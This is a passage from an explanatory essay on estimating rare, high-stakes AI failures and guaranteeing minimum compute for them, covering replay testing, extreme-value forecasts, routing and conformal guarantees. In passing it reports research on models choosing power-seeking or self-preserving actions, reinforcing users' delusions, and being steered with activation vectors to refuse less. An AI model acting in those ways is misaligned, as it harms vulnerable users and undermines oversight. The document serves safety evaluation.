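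Grading also adds error. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. If two clinicians make independent errors and are equally likely to err in either direction, 74% agreement means each is wrong about 15% of the time. Such a grader would report a true failure rate of 2% as 16.4% and one of 4% as 17.8%. Distinguishing the two versions in the running example would then take about 11,000 cases per version instead of 1,140. Clinicians probably agree more often on routine answers than on these difficult ones, but a test for rare failures needs a grader that almost never marks a good answer as bad.

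OpenAI's February and May 2026 updates give no newer prevalence figures. If the 2025 shares still hold, they represent more people now. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than one billion weekly users, so 0.07% would be more than 700,000 people a week and 0.15% more than 1.5 million.

Most of the newer results come from simulated or difficult conversations:

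- In long conversations about suicide or self-harm, safe responses rose by 50% in the tests that OpenAI reported in May 2026. In those about harm to others, they rose by 16%.
- OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* takes these figures from a *Wall Street Journal* report of October 2026.
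- Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants in an evaluation published in August 2026. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

These are large improvements, but none of the percentages is a rate for real users. Transluce designed many of its 157 simulated users as difficult edge cases. MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's open test set, contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, 28.3% of them emergencies. Its creators warn that its mix of topics does not match the mix in ChatGPT, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*.

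A general benchmark can have the opposite problem of too few severe cases. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) found 332 mental-health conversations among the 5,000 in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Only 4.5% of the 332 concerned a suicidal crisis and 0.9% psychosis, or about 15 and 3 conversations. Even if a model answered all of them well, its failure rate could be as high as 18% on suicidal crises and 63% on psychosis. (These are exact bounds, because 3 ÷ n is too high for such small samples.)

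### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most safety tests give little information about how often failures will occur in use, because they cover too few situations, don't represent real traffic, and are usually recognisable as tests. The researchers instead take recent conversations with identifying details removed, replace the old model's last answer with one from the new model, and count the failures.

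OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test of this method on several GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour before release. Across all the models, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were about ten times larger. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in the GPT-5.4 study, when a behaviour's rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the predicted direction was correct 92% of the time. On changes of that size, the method did better than the hard prompts OpenAI used for launch decisions.

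Outsiders can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Predictions from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI found that 95% of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. Predictions this accurate could separate a common failure from a very rare one, but often could not detect a doubling of the failure rate.

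OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In the running example, high-stakes failures rise from one request in 10,000 to one in 5,000, well above that limit. But if the assistant failed on 2% of the 100 daily questions about infants' doses, those failures would make up only one request in 500,000. Replay also uses past conversations, so it can miss failures on requests that people only start making after a release.

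### Forecasting the worst query

Some failures are so severe that a developer wants to anticipate them before seeing even one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to do this by extending a trend from a small evaluation to a much larger number of queries. They start from each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that any one answer to it will be bad. The forecast works as follows:

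1. Take m evaluation queries from the same distribution as the queries expected in use, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, estimate the share S of all queries that would score higher as i ÷ (m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S = aψ + b.
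5. Extend the line to S = 1 ÷ n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. The forecast score is ψ = −(log n + b) ÷ a, which converts back to a probability as p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Step 4 depends on the *Gumbel-tail assumption*. In extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, the top of many distributions approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which log S falls in a straight line as the score rises. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then divides −log p by the same factor.

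For example, suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the riskiest query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries. If this pattern continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², or 1%, and the riskiest in 100,000 will have a probability of 10%. The developer would probably see no bad answers in the evaluation, but would forecast that someone will soon find a query that often produces them.

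Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They did this for two Claude models and their base versions. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer.

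The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in a comparison that used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Even these errors were small in absolute terms because the true probabilities were mostly tiny. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

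The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where no evaluation prompt had raised the probability above 0.5, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

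None of these tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and the evaluation queries always came from the same source as the queries being forecast. A real service may receive billions of queries from people who change what they ask once they see what the model can do. The method is also little use for comparing the 2% and 4% failure rates in the running example, where counting failures works better. It suits failures so harmful that even one query likely to cause such a failure would be unacceptable.

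### Estimating very small probabilities

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for each evaluation query, and repeated sampling is an expensive way to estimate small ones. In the study that found harmful answers by asking the same questions 10,000 times, Angell and colleagues also developed a cheaper method, based on importance sampling. They deliberately make an unsafe version of the model, sample answers from that, and reweight them with the same kind of multiplier that developers use on logged answers:

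estimated probability = average of h × (P_original ÷ P_unsafe)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and each P is the probability that the model in question gives that answer. Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each harmful answer. The average is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version would contain about 250 harmful ones, while a sample of the same size from the original would almost certainly contain none.

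Angell and colleagues create the unsafe version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, which makes the model less likely to refuse. They then adjust the method to keep the two models' answers similar, which avoids very large multipliers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and depends on an automatic judge to recognise harmful answers.

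Small changes in wording can make a harmful answer much more likely. The researchers had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. For Phi-4, one question about spreading xenophobia had an estimated one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, while its riskiest rewrite had a 19% chance. A tester who tries only one wording may therefore learn little about how the model responds to others.

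Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewritten queries to predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but this was a much easier test than forecasting for a large service. The second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split can put different wordings of the same request in both groups.

### When the evaluation lacks the dangerous case

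*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines why extreme-value forecasts go wrong. Some of the error is noise, because a line through ten points depends heavily on which queries were in the evaluation. This noise tends to make forecasts too high, which fits the results of Jones and colleagues. The forecast can also be too high or too low if the true tail is curved. The most dangerous error occurs when users ask a rare kind of question that the evaluation doesn't contain. The line is then fitted only to other kinds of questions, so the forecast can be far too low.

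Schwarzer and Niekum found such underestimates on real prompts. They took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen because its error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the second set was only eight times as large. Jones and colleagues may have seen fewer underestimates because one model wrote all their queries for a given substance, while real users ask more varied questions.

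A better forecasting formula can't solve this if a model's answers to common questions reveal little about its answers to rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest risks in the large set from the small one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. This training could make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method blocks the part of each adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk.

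They tested the new method on a game in which a small language model must keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so an evaluation set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the new method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which makes a typical error nearly eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training and a correction to the forecast each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a second test, where an agent had to avoid rare traps in a grid, the new method did about as well as ordinary training, with factors of 14 and 15. A variant designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2.

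These results are promising, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but the training sets contained the same rare kinds of prompt as the tests. A developer would need to know about a kind of failure and have examples of it before this training could make it predictable.

In the running example, an evaluation of 1,000 randomly chosen requests has a 90% chance of containing no question about infants' doses. In that case, a forecast based on it would describe only the worst of the other requests. The operator could instead evaluate 1,000 questions about infants' doses, but collecting them from live traffic would take ten days. Experts could write them sooner, though they might not think of the phrasing a worried parent would use or anticipate a mistake the assistant has never made.

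## Saving compute, and guaranteeing a minimum where errors are costly

An operator can shift failures onto high-stakes requests without retraining anything, by changing which requests get the most compute. Suppose the operator in the running example has a strong model and a weaker one that uses less compute, and has enough compute for 99,500 strong-model answers a day. The weaker model fails on 5% of ordinary requests and 4% of high-stakes ones. The strong model lowers the high-stakes failure rate to 2%. It also lowers the failure rate on the hardest tenth of ordinary requests by 10 percentage points, but does no better than the weaker model on the rest.

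A router that maximises average accuracy uses each strong-model answer where it prevents the most failures. Each one prevents 0.10 failures on a hard ordinary request and 0.02 on a high-stakes request, so the router uses all 99,500 on hard ordinary requests. The failure rate is then 4% in both slices, the same as for the new version in the running example.

Moving 5,000 of those answers to the high-stakes slice would prevent 100 high-stakes failures a day and cause 500 more ordinary ones, at no extra cost. That is worth doing whenever the stakes weight is above 5, but this router never does it because it would raise the average failure rate from 4.0% to 4.04%. The router gives the high-stakes slice lower priority because the cheap model already does fairly well there. Ranking answers by benefit per unit of cost can make this worse. If a careful answer about medicines takes twice as many tokens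 as other answers, its already lower score is halved.

### Ranking requests by the cost of failure

He and colleagues build the cost of failure into the routing rule. They sort coding tasks into three classes. A low-consequence failure is cosmetic, such as a badly worded log message. A medium-consequence failure does limited damage, such as a function that returns a wrong value. A high-consequence failure might silently corrupt data, bypass a permission check or delete something for good. Using their weights w of 0, 1 and 2, they choose how much compute each task gets so as to minimise

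w₁(1 − p₁) + w₂(1 − p₂) + … + wₙ(1 − pₙ)

within a fixed budget, where pᵢ is the chance of solving task i with the compute it receives. If there are two levels of compute and every upgrade costs the same, upgrading a task raises its chance of success by some amount Δ and lowers the sum by w × Δ. The best plan is therefore to upgrade the tasks with the highest w × Δ. In the running example, with a stakes weight of 1,000, a high-stakes request scores 20 and a hard ordinary one 0.1.

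Δ is hard to know before anyone has tried the task. He and colleagues asked two language models to predict from each bug report how often a basic and an advanced coding agent would succeed. The correlation between the predicted and actual gains from using the advanced agent was between −0.07 and +0.05. Their practical scheduler therefore ranks tasks by predicted consequence alone.

Such a scheduler is needed because the five reasoning models in the study showed little or no tendency to reason more when failure would do more harm. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the rank correlation between consequence and reasoning length was 0.002. It was 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.24 for OpenAI's o4-mini, whose reasoning was 20.5% and 31.4% longer, respectively, on high-consequence tasks than on low-consequence ones. The other two models often reached their token limits regardless of the task, so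 they had little room to adjust.

The main experiment used the recorded results of 16 public coding systems on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The four weakest systems represented cheap compute and the four strongest represented premium compute. Each routing strategy could upgrade 75 tasks from cheap to premium compute. Upgrading every task would have raised average success on the 44 high-consequence tasks from 7% to 59%.

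| Basis for choosing the 75 upgrades | Success on high-consequence tasks | Success on all tasks | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.4% | 18.0% | 231.2 |
| Difficulty, measured from past results | 6.8% | 5.4% | 268.3 |
| Difficulty, predicted from the bug report | 29.0% | 18.1% | 224.0 |
| Consequence, predicted from the bug report | 51.1% | 18.4% | 209.8 |
| Predicted consequence × measured gain | 50.6% | 27.4% | 186.0 |

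Ranking by predicted consequence raised success on high-consequence tasks from 19.4% to 51.1%, but lowered it on the other 256 tasks from about 18% to 13%. Overall success stayed near 18%, so the average alone would hide both changes.

He and colleagues emphasise that ranking tasks by predicted consequence cut the weighted loss by 21.8% compared with routing by measured difficulty. But routing by difficulty is a weak baseline, because it did worse than random choice. Even the strongest systems failed at many of the hardest tasks, so sending those tasks to a stronger system achieved nothing. Compared with random choice, ranking by predicted consequence cut the loss by about 9%. On a separate set of 140 database tasks, the reduction was only about 3%.

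The last row of the table relies on the measured gain from each upgrade, which no operator would know in advance. It shows what better forecasts of Δ could achieve. Overall success would rise by half, but success on high-consequence tasks would not improve.

In the main experiment, an upgrade meant a different system as well as more compute. A second experiment used a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, with eight attempts at some tasks and one at the rest. A task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Ranking tasks by predicted consequence to decide which got eight attempts again cut the weighted loss by about 10% compared with choosing them at random.

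The results depend on which model rates the consequences. In the main experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted each task's consequences from the bug report and also assigned the reference labels after seeing the correct fix. It identified 39 of the 44 high-consequence tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the predictions instead, it identified only 23, and success on the high-consequence tasks fell to 36.9%. A DeepSeek model rated 54.7% of the tasks high-consequence, compared with Qwen's 14.7%, and ranking by consequence can't help much when more than half of the tasks are rated that highly.

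The Qwen labels have some outside support. When software maintainers copy a fix into older releases, they usually consider the bug serious. They had done this for 8.3% of the tasks labelled low-consequence, 20.6% of the medium ones and 41.9% of the high ones. Neither the labels nor the copied fixes measure the damage that a wrong fix would have done.

### When difficulty is the better guide

Routing by difficulty works well when extra compute helps most on hard problems. He and colleagues found this on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, where the stronger model raised success from 65.3% to 82.3%, with larger gains on harder problems. They then assigned made-up stakes to the problems at random. Routing by difficulty gave the lower loss when a high-stakes error counted up to ten times as much as a low-stakes one, but routing by consequence did better at thirty times.

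Ranking by consequence also helps little when all failures are about equally serious. Qwen classed only three of 150 sampled database questions as high-consequence, and ranking by consequence did about as well as random choice. The choice of strategy also hardly matters when the stronger model is no better than the cheaper one. On a set of questions about company finances, o4-mini answered 64.2% correctly and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini 66.2%.

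The crossover between ten and thirty times does not always hold. In a live trial with 300 mathematical and financial questions, He and colleagues declared stakes of $10,000, $1 million or $10 million. Compared with random routing, routing by difficulty cut the weighted loss by 32.7%, and routing by consequence cut it by 18.8%. The consequence router sent fewer questions to the stronger model (19.3% against 25.3%), which may explain part of the gap.

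An operator should therefore measure whether the strong model does better on questions about medicines before paying to use it there. The answer may also depend on the setting. He and colleagues had two models rate the same 100 coding tasks, first as if the software belonged to a hobby project and then as if it ran a safety-critical industrial system. Of the tasks one model rated in the top quarter for the hobby project, only 36% were also in its top quarter for the industrial system. For the other model, the figure was 52%.

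### Floors and weights

A ranking promises nothing to any particular request. Qwen predicted that 84 tasks were high-consequence, but there were only 75 upgrades, so at least nine of those tasks had to make do with the cheap systems. A compute floor rules this out. Let S be the set of requests assigned to the slice, κ(x) the compute that request x receives, and m the guaranteed minimum. The floor is the condition

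κ(x) ≥ m for every x in S

The operator can then distribute the rest of the budget B however it likes, for example to maximise average accuracy. If the guarantee concerns model strength or tools, κ(x) stands for the model or set of tools instead of an amount of compute.

In the example at the start of this section, a stakes weight of 1,000 and a floor both send all 5,000 high-stakes requests to the strong model. The results differ when the weight is low or the estimated gain is wrong. With a weight of 4, a high-stakes request scores 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, less than the 0.10 of a hard ordinary request, so weighting leaves it with the weaker model. If the router wrongly estimates that the strong model is no better on questions about infants' doses, those questions score zero however large the weight is. A floor would still send them to the strong model, because it does not depend on the estimated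 gain.

For the same reason, a floor can waste compute. It sends a request to the strong model even when the weaker one would have done just as well, whereas a weighted rule with good estimates would use that compute elsewhere. A floor suits a slice where the operator trusts its judgement about stakes more than its estimates of gain. The results of He and colleagues suggest that this situation is common, at least for coding tasks.

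The guarantee also has to fit within the compute budget. If the slice contains N requests, the floor needs N × m units of compute, which can't exceed B. Suppose a fault cuts the supply of strong-model answers from 99,500 a day to 3,000. A weighted rule would give all 3,000 to high-stakes requests and leave the other 2,000 high-stakes requests with the weaker model. An operator that has promised a floor has to decide in advance how to handle those 2,000, for example by queueing them or sending them to a human, or the guarantee will fail when demand is highest.

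Guaranteeing a minimum amount of compute for high-stakes uses doesn't guarantee good results. An operator who wants to limit failures in those uses has to set that limit separately and check it by measuring performance on them alone.

### A shortage that overall limits did not reveal

Wang's report for Tencent describes a cost-saving controller that stayed within every overall limit but gave one kind of task too few resources. At each turn, the controller chooses three settings between 0 and 1: how much of the conversation to keep, how detailed a prompt to write, and how much tool use to allow. On its own, it often chose extreme settings. An audit found at least one setting above its danger threshold in 79.7% of cases, usually the one for prompt detail.

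Wang therefore limited each setting to a range that had worked in tests, with a maximum of 0.50 for tools. The audit then found no setting above its threshold. But the limits set no minimum for tools, and the average tool budget was only 0.09. That may be enough for small talk, but an agent that must inspect files, edit code and run tests needs more. When Wang replayed past sessions, 64.1% of the coding tasks that needed tools got too small a tool budget.

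The repair is a floor with a ceiling above it:

final tool budget = min(0.50, max(controller's choice, estimated need))

If the controller chooses 0.09 and the task needs an estimated 0.30, the agent gets 0.30. If the estimated need is 0.70, it gets 0.50, the ceiling. The ceiling exists because large tool budgets sometimes made results worse. In a separate test, high settings led to what Wang calls phantom-tool failures, and quality fell by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

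With the repair, the share of coding tasks with too small a tool budget fell from 64.1% to 1.0%. The floor also raised estimated token use by 23%, from 52.8% to 65.1% of the original level, reducing estimated savings from 47.2% to 34.9%.

All of these figures come from an offline replay, in which no agent carried out a task with the new budgets. Wang estimated the token savings with a statistical model, and could count budgets that looked too small but not tasks that failed because of them. The replay is good evidence that overall limits can hide a shortage, but much weaker evidence that the repair makes coding agents more successful.

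An average quality score might not have revealed the shortage either. In Wang's main experiment, which did use live models, a language model scored the answers. The controller without the coding repair used 17.4% fewer tokens than a cautious baseline, and its average quality score was 0.894, compared with the baseline's 0.899. On code generation, both scored 0.88.

### The price of a floor

If the operator sends a share q of requests to a model that uses k times the usual compute, total compute rises by a fraction q × (k − 1). The detector from the running example flags 14,700 requests a day, or 1.47% of traffic. Running these at ten times the usual compute adds the equivalent of 132,300 ordinary requests to a daily total of 1,000,000, or about 13%.

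Most of that money goes on false alarms. Only 4,750 of the flagged requests are high-stakes, and they account for 4.3 percentage points of the increase. The other 9 points come from using the strong model to answer ordinary requests. If the strong model cuts the failure rate from 4% to 2%, the floor prevents 95 high-stakes failures a day, at a cost of about 1,390 units each. If an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent, that is $1.39 for each failure prevented.

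The stricter detector, with 80% recall, flags 5,990 requests and would reduce the increase to 5.4% while preventing 80 failures. The looser detector prevents 15 more failures a day for another 78,390 units, or $5.23 per additional failure prevented. That may still be cheap for preventing a wrong dose, but an operator should look at this figure when choosing a threshold, because the average of $1.39 hides it.

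If an operator's budget is fixed, the floor causes more ordinary failures instead. Suppose the operator has only the 99,500 strong-model answers from the start of this section and uses 14,700 of them for flagged requests. If flagged ordinary requests are as likely to be hard as other ordinary requests, about 13,700 hard ordinary requests lose their strong-model answers, which causes about 1,370 more ordinary failures a day. The floor is then worthwhile at any stakes weight above about 14, compared with 5 for a perfect detector.

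These sums are based on requests of equal length. If conversations about medicines or money are longer than average, they use a larger share of compute than their share of requests, and the floor takes more compute than calculated. It is therefore better to count tokens than requests.

### Rerouting in ChatGPT

OpenAI set a floor of this kind when it rerouted ChatGPT conversations that showed signs of acute distress. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT‑5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. It expected the extra compute to help because reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests and were harder to manipulate.

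Later that month, users of the older GPT‑4o model noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages, and many objected. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes the reply from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Turley said that OpenAI had begun testing a safety routing system that could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT‑5 designed for sensitive topics. He said the system decided whether to switch for each message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

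The complaint had some merit. People had chosen a model, and the system overrode their choice based on a guess about their state of mind. The detector will sometimes be wrong, and someone writing a sad short story may find the change of tone patronising. But a minimum safeguard that users could turn off would do little for a person in crisis who prefers the more agreeable model. Telling people about the switch when it happens, rather than only when they ask, would partly address the complaint.

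Switching models message by message saves compute, but once the system has switched back, it can send an innocent-looking follow-up question to the default model even though the danger hasn't passed.

In late October, OpenAI reported that it had rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. But it had also updated the default model and published no separate figure for rerouting, so outsiders cannot tell how much rerouting contributed to the fall in undesired answers described earlier.

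OpenAI's prevalence figures suggest that guaranteeing a minimum would itself take little extra compute. The three categories OpenAI measured add up to at most 0.09% of messages. Giving those messages ten times the usual compute would raise the total by about 0.8% if the detector were perfect. If it also flagged 1% of all other messages, the increase would be nearly 10%.

### Requests that get no help from a floor

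A floor doesn't help with high-stakes requests that the detector misses. In the earlier calculation, the detector missed 250 high-stakes requests a day, and these accounted for 50 of the new version's 200 high-stakes failures. Using a strong model that halved the other 150 failures would reduce the total to 125, and using one that eliminated them would still leave 50.

Any safeguard that starts with a detector has this weakness. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that Common Sense Media, a child-safety organisation, linked a dozen teenage test accounts to parents' accounts and sent messages about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts can take a few hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that a technical fault may have caused a delay.

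A guaranteed minimum of compute can also fail to improve a request's result. *CascadeRec* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommendation system that the software company Workday uses to suggest reports and other documents to financial analysts. A language model that uses little compute ranks the candidate documents for every request. A router then gives some requests more compute, for example by running the model three times and combining the results. The researchers initially expected users with little history to need more compute, because the system knows little about them.

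They tested this on public records of electronics purchases from Amazon. For each of 1,000 people, they showed the system only the last 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 purchases and asked it to rank 20 products, including the one the person chose next. A score of 1 means the right product always came first. An ordinary recommendation algorithm, which learns from all customers' purchases, provided the starting order.

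| Method, with Mistral-Small-24B as the language model | Score with 1 purchase visible | Score with 5 purchases visible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm, no language model | 0.507 | 0.542 |
| Language model, run once | 0.356 | 0.479 |
| Three runs of the same prompt | 0.337 | 0.443 |
| Three runs with different prompts | 0.340 | 0.450 |

The language model made the ranking worse, and tripling the compute made it even worse. With a second model, Qwen3.5-27B, the extra runs made little difference. For users with one visible purchase, the score went from 0.410 to 0.419 with repeated prompts and to 0.408 with different prompts.

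Zhao and colleagues think the model lacked information, not reasoning ability. The ordinary algorithm draws on data about what thousands of other customers bought together, while the language model had only product titles and a very short history. Running the language model again tended to repeat the same mistake.

The evidence that the extra runs did harm is weaker than the table suggests. The significance tests compared each method with the ordinary algorithm, not with a single run of the language model, so the further drop from 0.356 to 0.337 could be partly due to chance. The extra compute also went to repeated and varied runs of the same model, not to a stronger model, and the task was ranking headphones, where errors are not high-stakes. Still, the result contradicts the assumption that extra compute can't make results worse.

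The same problem can arise in high-stakes uses. If the assistant needs a baby's weight to work out a dose and the user hasn't given it, ten times as much reasoning won't supply it. Zhao and colleagues recommend giving the model better information before giving it more samples. The minimum for questions about doses might therefore include access to a medicines database and a requirement to ask for missing facts, as well as a stronger model.

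The kind of compute matters too. When He and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1,024 and 16,000 tokens of thinking on 80 coding tasks, its success rate varied between 6% and 15% with no clear trend. A guaranteed minimum of 16,000 thinking tokens would therefore have helped very little. In their other experiment, going from one attempt to eight raised the success rate from 14.2% to 37.0%. But extra attempts help only if something can pick out the right answer, as tests often can for code but seldom can for advice.

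A floor can also fail without anyone noticing. In one of the tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen used up its token budget writing essays about films when it should have produced a list. On 97% of requests, the system found no usable ranking and fell back on the ordinary algorithm's order. Average quality looked normal because it matched the ordinary algorithm's, and the fault was visible only in a log of unusable outputs. Workday's live system also returns the lower-compute model's answer if the higher-compute treatment takes too long, and operators can reduce the number of higher-compute answers when traffic is heavy. Such cuts are sensible for recommendations, but to guarantee a minimum, the operator would have to exempt the slice from them and record every request that did not get the guaranteed minimum.

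### Guarantees that hold only on average

Some recent methods save compute while promising to keep errors below a chosen rate. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, do this for reasoning models, which often go on thinking after they have found the answer. Their method watches a signal of the model's confidence. It stops the reasoning when confidence passes an upper threshold, and also when confidence is rising so slowly that the problem looks hopeless. The user chooses an acceptable level of risk ε, and the method uses a set of test questions with known answers to find thresholds that satisfy

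P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

R is the expected loss from stopping early, and δ is the accepted chance that an unlucky set of test questions leads to thresholds that are too loose. For the upper threshold, R is the chance that the model stops confidently on a wrong answer. The method allows for bad luck by adding a safety margin that shrinks as the number of test questions grows. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the method kept errors below the target with only 50 test questions, while thresholds chosen without the margin often let errors exceed it.

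But R is an average over all questions. If a slice has prevalence p,

R = (1 − p) × (risk on other requests) + p × (risk in the slice)

The guarantee therefore limits the risk in the slice only to ε ÷ p. With ε at 5% and p at 0.5%, that limit is 1,000%, so every answer in the slice could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold. An overall guarantee puts no limit on the risk in any slice whose prevalence is below ε. A smaller δ does not help, because it only makes the guarantee about the average more certain.

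The rule for giving up adds a risk because it saves compute on questions where confidence rises slowly, and these may include rare or complicated medical questions. If it stops too early on a few of them, average performance will hardly change.

Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, start from an existing policy and change as few of its decisions as possible while keeping the overall rate of unacceptable outcomes below ε. In one experiment, a small fast model answered multiple-choice questions, and a larger model in thinking mode was available as a fallback. For each question x, the method estimates

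Δ(x) = (chance that the fast model is wrong) − (chance that the thinking model is wrong)

and switches to the thinking model when Δ(x) is above a threshold. With an error limit of 30%, it switched on 48% of questions, while switching at random needed 63% to reach the same error rate. It used 19% less compute.

In the example at the start of this section, the cheap model alone fails on 4.995% of requests. With an overall limit of 4.0%, this method would first switch the requests with the largest Δ, which are the 99,500 hard ordinary requests. That would bring the failure rate to exactly 4.0%, so the method would stop there and leave every high-stakes request with the cheap model. It too would therefore assign requests the same way the new version does.

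The operator can avoid this by counting only severe losses as unacceptable. Joshi and colleagues let the user set the cutoff. In their test on chest X-rays, each combination of diagnosis and decision had a loss between 0 and 10, and only losses of 7 or more counted as violations. Ordering more tests never had a loss above 6, so it was always an acceptable fallback. The method switched to this fallback in 6% of cases, which cut violations from 4% to 2%, while the average loss rose from 0.53 to 0.63.

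An operator could likewise count only high-stakes failures and set a limit of 150 per million requests. But the method estimates the violation rate from a calibration sample and adds one imaginary violation to be safe. Even with no violations in n requests, the estimate is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so getting below the limit would take at least 6,666 correctly labelled requests. The operator could instead choose thresholds using only high-stakes requests and set a separate limit for them. That requires enough graded high-stakes cases, and the guarantee covers only requests like those in the sample.

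### Confining costly safeguards to the riskiest tasks

A floor requires little extra compute, which has led to a broader argument about AI safety. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, an online essay, argues that expensive safeguards could survive competition if a company applied them only to the few actions that could lead to catastrophe. People often object that a company paying for such safeguards will lose customers to one that doesn't, but this assumes the safeguards must apply to everything. If only 0.1% of an AI system's actions could lead to catastrophe, using 100 times as much compute on those actions would raise the total by only about 10%. The extra resources could go toward closer monitoring, or toward separate models that are easier to inspect and have gone through more checks. Research on safeguards that are far too expensive for general use could therefore still be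 valuable.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on finding the 0.1% of requests that need the extra compute. If each flagged request got 100 times the compute, the detector in the running example would raise the total by 146%, because it flags 1.47% of requests. Even a perfect detector would raise it by nearly 50%, since 0.5% of requests are high-stakes. The more compute a safeguard uses, the more each false alarm wastes, so the argument works best for risks that are easy to recognise.

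The essay's second suggestion is that a company can arrange its work so that dangerous actions pass through a few controlled points. Firms already do this with money by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and having everyone else submit requests. Similarly, a cheap model could discuss a payment with the user but have no power to send it, and a better-protected model would check every transfer. The operator would not need to guess which conversations are about money, because no transfer could happen anywhere else. This works for actions that need a tool but not for advice, since any model that can talk to a user can recommend the wrong dose of a drug.

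A commenter on the essay asked what the "top n%" of tasks would be ranked by, and pointed out that AI companies already run classifiers on every prompt to detect dangerous uses. The reply was that those classifiers are mainly for blocking hazardous questions, such as how to build a bomb, whereas the proposal concerns legitimate work in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as changes to an important database. The two need different detectors, because a request to tidy up a hospital's database contains nothing suspicious and refusing it would help nobody.

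The essay acknowledges that the idea fails if risk is spread thinly over all tasks, but considers this unlikely. Some risks are spread this way, though. Angell and colleagues worked out a case in which a model had a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to each query, so there was no riskier group of queries to protect. A compute-intensive check on 0.1% of those queries would catch about one harmful answer in a thousand.

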